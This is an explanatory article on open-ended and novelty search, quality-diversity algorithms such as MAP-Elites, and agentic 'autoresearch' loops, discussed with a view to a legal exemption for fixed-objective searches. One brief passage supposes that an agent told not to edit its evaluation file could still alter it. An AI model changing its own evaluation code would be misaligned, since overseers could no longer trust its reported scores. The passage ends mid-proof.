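# Open-ended search, novelty search and model-judged interestingness with no fixed objective

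## What it means for a search to have a fixed objective

In an automated search, a computer program generates many candidates, tests each one and builds on those that do well. Machine-learning researchers use such searches to choose training settings, design neural networks, evolve robot controllers and, now that language models can write working code, run small research projects. In most of this work, people choose a measure of success beforehand, such as the error rate on a set of images, and the program tries to improve it. That measure is the search's objective. (Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed candidates by mutation and selection, call it a fitness function.) The objective is fixed if people set it before the search begins and the search cannot change it.

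Some methods drop the measure or loosen it. Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity algorithms collect many different solutions, each the best found of its kind. Other systems let tasks evolve alongside the agents that solve them, or use a language model to judge which experiments look interesting. How far these methods do without a fixed objective is partly a technical question, but it also matters for law, because a ban on AI self-improvement would need a way to distinguish the research it forbids from the automated search engineers run every day.

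### The search loop

Nearly every automated search repeats one cycle. The program proposes candidates, an evaluator judges their worth, the program keeps some and discards the rest, and the next proposals start from what it kept. The evaluator can be a formula, a test suite, a person or another model.

Hyperparameter search is the plainest case. Hyperparameters are the settings that a learning algorithm does not adjust for itself, such as the size of its learning steps or the number of layers in a network. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, set the problem out as follows. Take a learning algorithm A, a training set D and a separate validation set V, on which the algorithm does not train. Running A on D with the settings λ produces a model, h_λ. A metric M, typically the error rate, scores that model on V. The search looks for

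min f(λ) = M(h_λ, V) over all λ in Λ, where h_λ = A(D, λ)

and Λ is the range of settings it may try. One evaluation of f costs a whole training run, which can take hours or days, so much of the field's effort goes into proposing well. Random search draws settings blindly. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings. Whichever proposer the researcher chooses, f stays the same.

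V should be separate from the training data. Many algorithms penalize complicated models, and the strength of that penalty is a hyperparameter. If the program chose the strength using the training score, which includes the penalty, it would always pick the weakest penalty allowed, and the penalty would serve no purpose. Scoring on fresh data prevents this. But the winning settings are still the ones that happened to suit V, so people need a third set of data to learn how good they are.

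This kind of tuning can decide which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues describe two cases. In one, researchers tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, an old and simple method, to sort product reviews into positive and negative. It reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks that were then the state of the art. In the other, a program tuned AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The metric was AlphaGo's win rate against a copy with the old settings, which rose from 50% to 66.5%.

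Neural architecture search applies the same loop to the design of a network. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, counted over 1,000 papers on it since 2020. *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) describes the usual setup as a space of possible architectures, a strategy for sampling from it, and a way of estimating how good each sample is, with validation accuracy as the quantity to maximise. To compare strategies with less computation, researchers have trained every architecture in some small spaces once and stored the results. One such benchmark covers about 400,000 architectures. A search on it looks up scores in a table instead of training networks, so the objective's value for every architecture is fixed before the search starts.

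The proposer can also be a language-model agent. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an agent a small language-model training setup with one file to edit, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps or discards the change based on the score, and repeats this about a hundred times a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen; lower is better. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one run of 700 experiments over two days found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

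Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, which covers hyperparameter search, architecture search and related methods. Karpathy answered that an agent able to write arbitrary code is a different class of method. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's metric, giving every method 24 hours of training time and three runs. All started at about 0.991 bits per byte. The best classical method, which could adjust only 14 numerical and categorical settings, lowered this to 0.9768. An agent free to rewrite the code reached 0.9814 with a mid-sized open model and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026. The difference between the Opus agent and the best classical method is well within the variation between runs. An agent that used the mid-sized model but could only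 choose values for the 14 settings reached 0.9904, barely better than the starting point.

The critics have a point about the loop, and so does Karpathy about what can go into it. The objective was the same throughout, but the range of candidates the program could propose varied from a 14-dimensional box to anything that can be written in a Python file.

### Three questions about an objective

When people say that a search "has an objective", they may be talking about whether it has a score, who set the score, or whether the search can change it.

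A search can run without any overall score. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures. Visitors pick the images they like, the program breeds variants of them, and other visitors can continue from any published image. Each visitor has preferences, but no score covers the whole system. Lehman and Stanley say that natural evolution also has no overall score and aims at no particular organism. They argue that maximising reproduction can't be the objective that explains complexity, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells.

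In hyperparameter search and in *autoresearch*, people set the score. A model could set it instead, by writing a test or by grading results by its own judgement, and then the people who launched the search may not know in advance which results will score well.

The last question, whether the search can change the score, is the easiest to confuse with something else, because a search can rewrite nearly everything about itself except its score. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) describes such a system. Its inner loop works like Karpathy's. Its outer loop, run by the same language model, reads the inner loop's source code, looks for bottlenecks, writes new search procedures in Python and inserts them while the inner loop is running. Over 30 experiments, the inner loop alone lowered bits per byte by about 0.009. With the outer loop added, the reductions in three runs were 0.065, 0.011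 and 0.058. These results show that large gains are possible on this task, but three runs with that much scatter are weak evidence of how often to expect them. The system has a fixed objective by the definition used here, because bits per byte measured the outcome throughout, even though the way of searching changed during the run.

"Cannot change" can mean that the search is unable to change the objective, or only that it has been told not to. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people choose no experiments once the search is under way, but an evaluator outside the loop takes the measurements, and the agents only read the results. Karpathy keeps the evaluation code in a file marked "do not modify". That is an instruction, and an agent that follows it may still be able to break it.

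A search's objective is part of its algorithm and can differ from what the people running the search want. Karpathy's score measures a tiny model trained for five minutes, but the purpose is to find changes that also help larger models. AlphaGo's tuners raised its win rate against an earlier configuration of itself, while DeepMind wanted it to beat human champions. Users can also have a definite goal that plays no part in the selection. In the maze experiments described in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the researchers want a robot that reaches the exit, but their novelty search ignores the exit when it chooses which robots to breed. The program checks whether any robot has reached the exit only to know when to stop.

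### Deception

In this literature, deception means that raising the objective step by step leads away from the best solution. This is why someone who wants a robot to reach the exit might leave the exit out of the score.

In a small maze, for example, a robot starts ten metres due west of its goal. A wall blocks the straight line between them nine metres from the start, forming the closed end of a pocket that opens towards the robot. To reach the goal, the robot must go five metres north, ten metres east and five metres south. The search scores each robot by its distance from the goal when its time runs out, so a lower score is better.

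| Where the robot stops | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|
| At the start | 10 m |
| Against the wall, on the straight line | 1 m |
| After the first five metres of the detour | 11.2 m |
| Halfway along the eastward stretch | 7.1 m |
| At the last corner, due north of the goal | 5 m |

A robot that drives straight ahead and jams against the wall scores 1, where lower is better. A robot that has found the start of the real route scores 11.2, which is worse than if it had never moved. Even at the last corner, with three quarters of the journey done, its score is still worse than that of the robot at the wall, and it stays worse until the robot is within a metre of the goal. A program that keeps the best scorers will fill up with robots at the wall and discard every robot that had started on the way out.

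Lehman and Stanley locate the fault in the objective function, since a cleverer algorithm guided by the same score will still be misled. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube and pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards, releases it. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that this definition is loose, and it is looser than the original one from 1987, which concerned how small groups of genes combine. It also makes deception depend partly on how the program generates candidates. In the maze above, the wall would not hinder a program that happened to generate the whole twenty-metre route at once. Specialists disagree about how much deception matters in general. Some have argued that the field overstates it, and one concluded that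 only problems with some deception are challenging.

Engineers can work around this problem by protecting unusual candidates from competition for a while, or by leading the search through a series of graded tasks, first to the northern corner and then along the corridor. Graded tasks work if the engineer already knows the route. Nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal, so Lehman and Stanley expect the problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious.

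### Behaviour descriptions, archives and stepping stones

The robot five metres to the north is a stepping stone, a candidate of little value from which the program later reaches a valuable one. Stepping stones are hard to recognise because they need not look like what they lead to. Lehman and Stanley report that on Picbreeder, the immediate ancestors of pictures that resemble cars or faces mostly do not resemble them, and visitors chose those ancestors because something else about them appealed. Visitors who set out to evolve a particular kind of image often failed. When researchers made finished Picbreeder images the target of an automated search with the same algorithm and encoding, the search could not effectively reproduce them.

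To keep possible stepping stones, a search needs an archive, which is a store of earlier candidates that it compares against or builds on. *autoresearch* barely has an archive, because it carries forward only the best version so far. Other methods keep hundreds or thousands of candidates, including many with poor scores.

The program also needs a way to tell candidates apart. Comparing their code or network weights works poorly, because many different networks can drive a robot into the same corner. Researchers therefore compare what candidates do, using a behaviour description, which is a short list of features of the result. In the maze experiments, this is usually just the place where the robot ends up, so two robots stuck in the same corner count as the same, while one that ends up in a new part of the maze counts as new. Lehman and Stanley have also used much longer descriptions, with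 400 numbers tracing nearly all of a robot's path.

A search with no goal in its score can still reflect a good deal of human judgement about which differences count. People choose the behaviour description, and Lehman and Stanley stress that they must fit it to the task, as they would a fitness function. If the description recorded only which way the robot faced at the end, the program could not distinguish ending in the corner from ending at the exit.

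### The fixed-objective exemption

These distinctions would matter legally under a law that bans AI self-improvement but exempts automated searches with a fixed objective, meaning one that people set before the search began and that the search cannot change. Automated searches without a fixed objective would not be exempt.

The rule is attractive because a broad ban would catch so much ordinary engineering. In the strict sense, a self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI system changes itself or its successor and the result takes part in the next change. Looser descriptions cover far more. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, describe architecture search and automated hyperparameter tuning as weak loops of recursive improvement that are arguably already running. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the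 Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, likewise treat both as constrained forms of self-modification. Few people want to ban a student from leaving a program to tune a learning rate overnight, but the looser descriptions would count that as AI self-improvement.

A drafter could try to exclude such work by insisting on the strict sense, but that boundary is hard to apply. Kahn points out that the agent in *autoresearch* adjusts a different and much smaller model, so it does not improve itself, but Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to use the method on its own models. A test based on the objective does not require deciding whether one model is another's successor. At least in simple cases, an inspector could read the definition of the score and the evaluation code before the run began. The tuning of AlphaGo would pass, and so would an architecture search for validation accuracy.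 *Autoresearch* and Qu and Lu's system, which rewrites its own search procedure as it runs, would also pass if neither could alter its evaluation file.

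## Novelty search: selecting for difference instead of progress

Novelty search is an otherwise ordinary evolutionary algorithm that breeds from the candidates that behave least like earlier ones, whether or not they come closer to what people want. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). *Abandoning Objectives*, their longer 2011 paper, tested it on mazes and a walking robot.

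### The algorithm

People first choose a behaviour description and a way of measuring the distance between two behaviours. The program then works as follows:

1. It generates a population of random candidates and starts an empty archive.
2. It runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It gives each candidate a novelty score by comparing its behaviour with the rest of the population and with the archive.
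4. It adds some behaviours to the archive, usually those whose novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. It breeds from the candidates with the highest novelty, mutates the offspring and returns to step 2.

The novelty score measures how empty the surrounding part of the behaviour space is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours nearest to x in the combined population and archive, and novelty is the average distance from x to them. Researchers choose k by experiment, and Lehman and Stanley used 15.

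Suppose a single number describes each behaviour, k is 2, and the search has already found behaviours at 1, 2, 3 and 9. A candidate at 2.5 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 3, each 0.5 away, so its novelty is 0.5. A candidate at 6 has its nearest neighbours at 3 and 9, each 3 away, so its novelty is 3. The program breeds from the candidate at 6, even if the behaviour people want is at 2.5.

The scores change as the search goes on. Before the program found 6, a candidate at 6.5 would also have scored 3, the average of 3.5 and 2.5. Once 6 is in the archive, the same candidate scores only 1.5.

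The archive keeps the search from returning to behaviors it has already explored. In the 2008 experiments, the threshold for entering the archive automatically fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% when more than four candidates entered in that time.

The rest of the evolutionary algorithm can stay the same. Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, an existing method that evolves neural networks, starting with very small ones and adding nodes and connections by mutation. They give two reasons why a search for anything new need not wander forever. Many networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to find than networks to try. NEAT also tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones, because small networks can do only simple things and, once those are used up, the search needs larger networks to produce anything new.

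### The maze experiments

The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show roughly which way the goal lies. Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. The hard maze is more deceptive because the route to the goal passes through places that score much worse than the dead ends.

They ran NEAT with three ways of choosing parents. One favoured robots that stopped close to the goal, one favoured robots that stopped in new places, and one chose at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run and otherwise the same settings. A run succeeded if a robot stopped within five units of the goal.

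| Parents chosen for | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

The averages cover successful runs, and individual runs varied widely. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. The novelty score contained no information about the goal, although the robot's sensors did.

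The hard maze is a favourable test for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley designed it to be deceptive. It is also enclosed by walls, so a search that keeps putting robots in new places will eventually put one at the goal.

A second experiment, in Lehman and Stanley's 2011 chapter, used 360 randomly generated mazes. The candidates were small programs built from instructions such as "turn left" and "check for a wall ahead", and each method had ten runs on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other methods and gained more from extra generations. But every method did worse as the shortest route to the goal grew longer, and the methods reliably solved few of the mazes where that route was more than 80 squares.

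### The walking robot

Walking is a harder problem, and nobody designed it to be deceptive. Lehman and Stanley gave a simulated two-legged robot 15 seconds to travel as far as it could. Its network had only two inputs, one for each foot, which showed whether that foot was touching the ground.

The objective-based runs rewarded distance from the starting point. The novelty runs compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second, so a robot could score well by falling in an unusual way. Lehman and Stanley argue that rewarding novelty helps because almost every early robot falls. Rewarding distance early on favours the robot that falls farthest, which has little to do with walking. Once a novelty search has tried the different ways of falling, only a robot that stays upright for a while can do anything new.

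This task has no finish line, so the paper compares distances instead of counting successes. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for objective-based search. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-based search travelled 6.8 metres. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

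The novelty runs had more information, since they used the robot's position at every second, while the objective used only its final position. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective could not have used the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. The distances are modest partly because the experiment left out both symmetry and rhythm to keep the problem difficult. Researchers usually build in one or both when they want a robot to walk well.

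Novelty search also found smaller networks. The best walkers had 88 connections on average, compared with 273 for objective-based search.

### Picbreeder images as targets

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six published Picbreeder pictures again, this time making each picture the target for the same evolutionary algorithm that had originally produced it. Picbreeder stores each picture as a network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness.

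In the experiment, a program replaced Picbreeder's visitors in choosing which pictures would breed, using a formula that compared each candidate's pixels with the target's. It had 150 candidates in each generation, ten times as many as Picbreeder, and up to 30,000 generations. It tried 20 times to reproduce each target picture.

| Target | Generations taken on Picbreeder | Attempts that succeeded | Average generations when successful |
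|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

Even the successful attempts produced bloated networks. The crescent's network had 7 connections on Picbreeder, but an average of 26 when the crescent was the target. Woolley and Stanley argue that the program made progress by correcting one patch of the picture at a time, and that each correction added structure.

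To check whether the formula was a bad measure of similarity, Woolley and Stanley gave the program the right network structure for the simplest picture and left it only five connection weights to adjust. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, taking 353 generations on average, so the formula can guide a search at least in an easy case. They argue that a more accurate formula would make the search do worse on hard cases. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a search using a good measure of resemblance to a skull would discard all three.

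This is strong evidence that resemblance to a finished picture is a poor guide to making it. It is weaker evidence against objectives in general, because the experiment both introduced a target and replaced human judgement with a pixel formula. The comparison is also uneven, because Picbreeder's visitors could choose any picture they liked, and it is much harder to produce one specified in advance. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm has produced the skull only once, but respond that an evolutionary algorithm should perhaps be judged on whether it keeps producing interesting things, not on whether it can produce the same thing twice.

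### The general argument against objectives

Stanley and Lehman later took their case to general readers in the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), which applies it to science, education and careers as well as to algorithms. The core of the argument is already in Lehman and Stanley's 2011 chapter:

1. A search with an objective keeps the candidates that come closest to the goal by some measure.
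2. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually do not resemble it. Humans have flatworm ancestors, but nobody comparing animals with humans would have picked out the flatworm.
3. A search with an ambitious objective therefore tends to discard the stepping stones it needs.
4. People can't correct the measure beforehand, because they would have to know the stepping stones already.
5. Natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have produced a great deal without a single overall goal, by building on whatever came before.
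6. Ambitious discoveries are therefore more likely to come from a search that collects new things and builds on them. The price is that people can't decide in advance what it will discover.

The argument depends most on the claim that stepping stones do not resemble the goal. This is true of only some goals, and it is hard to know which ones before trying. The medium maze also had misleading dead ends, but objective-based search still solved it in all 40 runs, though more slowly than novelty search.

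The historical examples don't fully support the conclusion. Lehman and Stanley say that technology and mathematics advance through people with many different and conflicting goals. This is a reason not to give a whole field one goal, but each inventor could still have one. Evolution also had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so its success is little evidence of what a search can do with limited computation.

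Lehman and Stanley also argue that progress toward a fixed goal eventually stops, either before the search reaches the goal, if the goal is deceptive, or once the search reaches it. The second claim holds for a goal that can be completed, such as reaching the exit of a maze, but it is weaker for a score that can keep rising, such as the distance a robot walks.

Dropping a misleading objective may not be enough to reach the goal. Novelty search also failed on most of the longest random mazes, and Lehman and Stanley conclude that it may be impossible to steer any search to the most ambitious goals. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they warn against concluding from their results that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search.

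### Where novelty search fails

The most basic limit of novelty search is that people supply the behaviour description. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper on learning algorithms, argues that what the search explores and how diverse its results are therefore depend on those people's beliefs.

When Lehman and Stanley changed the description in the hard maze, the amount of detail mattered less than whether the description distinguished stepping stones from dead ends. Using 400 numbers to trace nearly the whole path did not significantly hurt performance. They also laid grids over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with the worst grid, which had only 16 squares, the search still solved the maze, though it took about three times as many evaluations as before. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search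 solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route as the same if they are equally far from the goal.

Novelty search also struggles in large, open behaviour spaces. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive out into empty space, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective-based search solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different. Outside the maze, a robot can score well by driving off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls. The formula rewards this distance just as it would give a candidate at 1,000 a novelty of 994 in the example with behaviours at 1, 2, 3 and 9. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted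 domains, and proposes having people guide it.

Geometry makes this worse as the number of dimensions grows. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, studied archives that grow by mutating earlier entries and keeping any result far enough from the rest. They searched parameter spaces, not behaviour spaces, but distances work the same way in both. In six dimensions, the points their method kept filled about 0.5% of the available volume, while the best possible packing fills about 37%. When the space has no boundary, growth also slows because most parents lie inside the region already explored and their offspring land there too.

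This seems to conflict with the maze result, where a description with 400 numbers did no harm. Experiments on simulated robot swarms suggest an explanation. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), Gomes, Urbano and Christensen described each swarm's behaviour with 50 numbers. The behaviours their search reached differed from one another much less than random lists of 50 numbers would. The 400 numbers in the maze are the coordinates of 200 points along a robot's path. A robot can't jump across the maze from one point to the next, so most lists of 400 numbers describe paths that no robot could take. The range of behaviours the robots can reach matters more than the length of the description, and it may be small even when the description is long. In a second task, where robots had to share a charging station, Gomes and colleagues found that some descriptions widened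 this range so much that novelty search became less effective.

Novelty search also doesn't reward refining what it finds. Once a robot has reached the exit, a faster robot that stops in the same place scores no higher for its speed. Researchers have responded to these problems by combining novelty with an ordinary score, or by requiring every candidate to pass a minimal criterion.

A theoretical result helps explain both the successes and the failures. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019) that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because a program can't sample behaviours directly. It can only change a network and see what the robot does, and random networks don't give an even spread of behaviours. Uniform sampling doesn't favour useful behaviours, though. That isn't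 a problem in a small enclosed maze, but if useful behaviours fill only a millionth of the space, finding one takes about a million candidates on average.

The search keeps moving after it has covered the space. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran it for 1,000 generations in a maze and with a robotic arm that pushes a ball. Offspring still landed far from their parents long after the population had reached every accessible area. This continued movement favours candidates whose mutated offspring spread widely, a property the researchers call evolvability. Some earlier studies had found that novelty search produced less evolvability than objective-based search in mazes with narrow corridors and in two-legged walking. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that solutions to these tasks are fragile, so few mutants survive the move from one new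 behaviour to another.

### Is novelty an objective too?

Novelty search scores each candidate for novelty and breeds from the highest scorers, so it may not have abandoned objectives entirely. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". Bowman and Grindrod say that it has two conflicting "meta-objectives", to reach far across a space and to leave no large holes in it. They also ask who decided which space to search, and why.

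Lehman and Stanley reply that in evolutionary computation an objective has always described where people want the search to go. Novelty favours no particular region, and it keeps changing because it depends on what the search has already found. In the worked example, the candidate at 6.5 lost half its score when the program found 6, but its distance from a goal would have stayed the same.

An experiment by Doncieux and colleagues shows that this difference has practical effects. They ran novelty search for a while, saved the archive and population, and then replaced the population with random candidates. In some runs, the program kept updating the set of behaviours it used for comparison, as usual. In others, the researchers froze that set, which turned novelty into an ordinary fixed objective because each behaviour kept the same score for the rest of the run. Evolvability dropped in both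 cases after the replacement. It soon recovered where the set kept changing, but where the set was frozen it stayed low, and the search lost the constant movement that distinguishes novelty search.

Much of the disagreement comes from answering different questions about an objective. One is whether the search has a score, and the critics are right that it does. Bowman and Grindrod's challenge about the choice of space concerns who set that score. People did, by writing the formula and choosing k, the distance measure and the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley's reply concerns whether the search can change the score. The search can't change the formula, but every discovery changes which behaviours the formula rewards.

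Novelty can be written as a function ρ(x, A), where A is everything the search compares x against. The function is fixed before the run, but the score of x is not, because A depends on what the search finds. Novelty search therefore has a fixed objective if "objective" means the scoring rule, but not if it means a ranking of possible results.

A law that exempts fixed-objective searches would have to specify which of these readings applies. Under the first, an inspector could approve novelty search after reading the formula and the behaviour description, as with a search that maximises validation accuracy. But the inspector could not tell from these which behaviours would score well after 500 generations.

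## Quality-diversity: the best of each kind

Novelty search will breed from a robot that falls over in a new way rather than one that walks slightly better than its parent. Quality-diversity algorithms also score performance, but use the score only to compare candidates of the same kind.

*Quality Diversity* (Pugh et al., 2016) defines the task as dividing the behaviour space into niches and maximising the same quality measure within each. All niches count equally, so the search should keep working on a niche even if its best candidates perform worse than those elsewhere.

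### Competition between neighbours

Lehman and Stanley (2011) developed the first algorithm of this type in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*. They worked with simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolve together. Earlier experiments with such creatures tended to end with a single type of body, because all the creatures competed with one another on a measure such as distance travelled. Rewarding only new bodies would produce more variety, but most of the creatures would be unable to move.

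Rewarding both novelty and distance travelled doesn't solve the problem, because some bodies suit fast movement better than others, so a good ant would still lose to a mediocre cheetah. Lehman and Stanley therefore gave each creature two scores, one for the novelty of its body and one for how well it moved compared with the 15 creatures with the most similar bodies. If the second score counts how many of these neighbours a creature beats, a small creature that travels 2 metres and beats 12 of its neighbours scores higher than a large one that travels 10 metres and beats only 4.

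The algorithm keeps the two scores separate and ranks one creature above another only if the first is at least as good on both and better on at least one. This lets it breed from creatures with unusual bodies, from the best movers among familiar bodies, and from compromises between the two.

Local competition produced a wider range of working bodies in a single run than global competition did. Its fittest creatures were less fit, though, because a population of fixed size that explores new niches has fewer places left for improving old ones. Lehman and Stanley argue that a variety of well-adapted creatures is more interesting than a single champion, but they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

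### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the neighbourhoods with a fixed grid. Neighbourhoods shift as the search goes on, and early in a run a creature's nearest neighbours may be quite unlike it. In the grid, a candidate competes only with the current occupant of its own cell. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. People choose a performance score f, such as a robot's speed, and a few features b, such as its height and weight. The features serve as the behaviour description, although they can also describe a body.
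2. They divide the range of each feature into intervals. The result is a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of robot, such as tall and light.
3. The program generates some random candidates, measures their performance and features, and puts each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
4. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate stored there.
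5. It measures the copy's performance and features. The features determine which cell the copy belongs in.
6. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the occupant, which it then discards. Otherwise it discards the copy.
7. It returns to step 4 until it runs out of time.

A mutated copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent. Mutating a tall robot, for example, may produce the best short robot so far. Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, however badly its occupant performs, so the program can build on stepping stones that an ordinary search would discard.

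Two numbers summarise the archive, coverage and QD-score. Coverage is the number of filled cells, sometimes given as a share of the cells that can be filled, since no robot may be able to have certain combinations of height and weight. QD-score is the sum of the performance scores in the filled cells.

Suppose an archive has four cells. The first, second and fourth hold candidates that score 8, 5 and 2, and the third is empty. Coverage is 3 and the QD-score is 15. If a candidate scoring 3 belongs in the empty cell, the program stores it, which raises coverage to 4 and the QD-score to 18. If a candidate scoring 7 then belongs in the first cell, the program discards it, because the occupant scores 8. A search that kept the four best candidates would have replaced the 2 with the 7.

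QD-score depends on the grid as well as the candidates. Four candidates scoring 5 each would total 20 and beat this archive, and a finer grid could raise an archive's total without any candidate improving. The score is useful mainly for comparing searches on the same grid.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. The features were connection cost and modularity, meaning how far a network divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling. It also found better networks within the cells, and its best network overall outperformed theirs. Most stored networks had parents with fairly similar features, but the four complete lineages that Mouret and Clune traced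 often crossed distant parts of the grid.

They called these data preliminary. The task is also deceptive, and the ordinary algorithm had no way to keep its population diverse, so it was a weak baseline.

### Preparing a robot for damage

A varied collection is especially useful when people don't know which solution they will need. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries that nobody had specified. Its gait has 36 adjustable parameters. The features were the share of time each leg spends on the ground, with five possible values per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program simulated 40 million gaits on an undamaged robot, scored them by walking speed and filled about 13,000 cells. This took about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

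When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result. It then updates its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. It stops once a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

The researchers damaged the robot in four ways, from shortening one leg to removing two, and ran 40 trials of the method for each. The median recovery took 66 seconds and eight test walks. Depending on the damage, the robot's new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait.

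Cully and colleagues also removed parts of the method in simulation to find out which mattered most. The table gives the median speed after 17 test walks with one leg missing.

| Method | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 |
| Gaits drawn at random from the archive | 0.21 |
| Bayesian optimisation within the archive, ignoring its stored speeds | 0.20 |
| Bayesian optimisation over the 36 parameters, with no archive | 0.04 |

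Most of the benefit came from the archive. Even picking gaits from it at random worked fairly well, because it already contained a good gait of nearly every kind.

The choice of features made little difference for the walking robot. Results were similar when the researchers drew six features at random from a list of 63. The choice mattered more for a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin, where the only features were the two coordinates of the gripper's final position. The arm always reached the bin under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but under the other two it succeeded in 60% and 80% of attempts. Cully and colleagues explain that the archive contained no suitable behaviour for those two cases, mainly because the features left out important differences between ways of moving the arm.

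The arm experiment also used different scores for building the archive and for using it. MAP-Elites favoured arm positions in which the joints had similar angles. After the damage, the score was the gripper's distance from the bin, where lower was better. People could therefore use the archive for a goal that the search had not used.

### When keeping variety finds the best solution

MAP-Elites can also be better at finding a single good solution. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared it with a plain evolutionary algorithm that replaces the worst member of its population whenever a new candidate beats it. The plain algorithm's population size equalled the number of cells in MAP-Elites, and both mutated candidates in the same way, so they differed only in which candidates competed with each other.

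One of their problems is to choose at most k of n items to maximize a score, where adding an item never lowers the score but helps less as the set grows. An example is placing sensors to cover as much ground as possible. The feature is the number of items chosen, so the archive keeps the best set found of each size.

Their proof follows MAP-Elites as it builds up a good set:

1. The program eventually reaches the empty set, by removing one item at a time.
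2. From any set, adding the right item closes at least 1/k of the gap between its score and the best possible score, OPT.
3. The program picks the right set to mutate with probability at least 1/(n + 1). It then adds the right item and changes nothing else with probability at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Each step therefore takes at most en(n + 1) evaluations on average.
4. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is no more than OPT/e.

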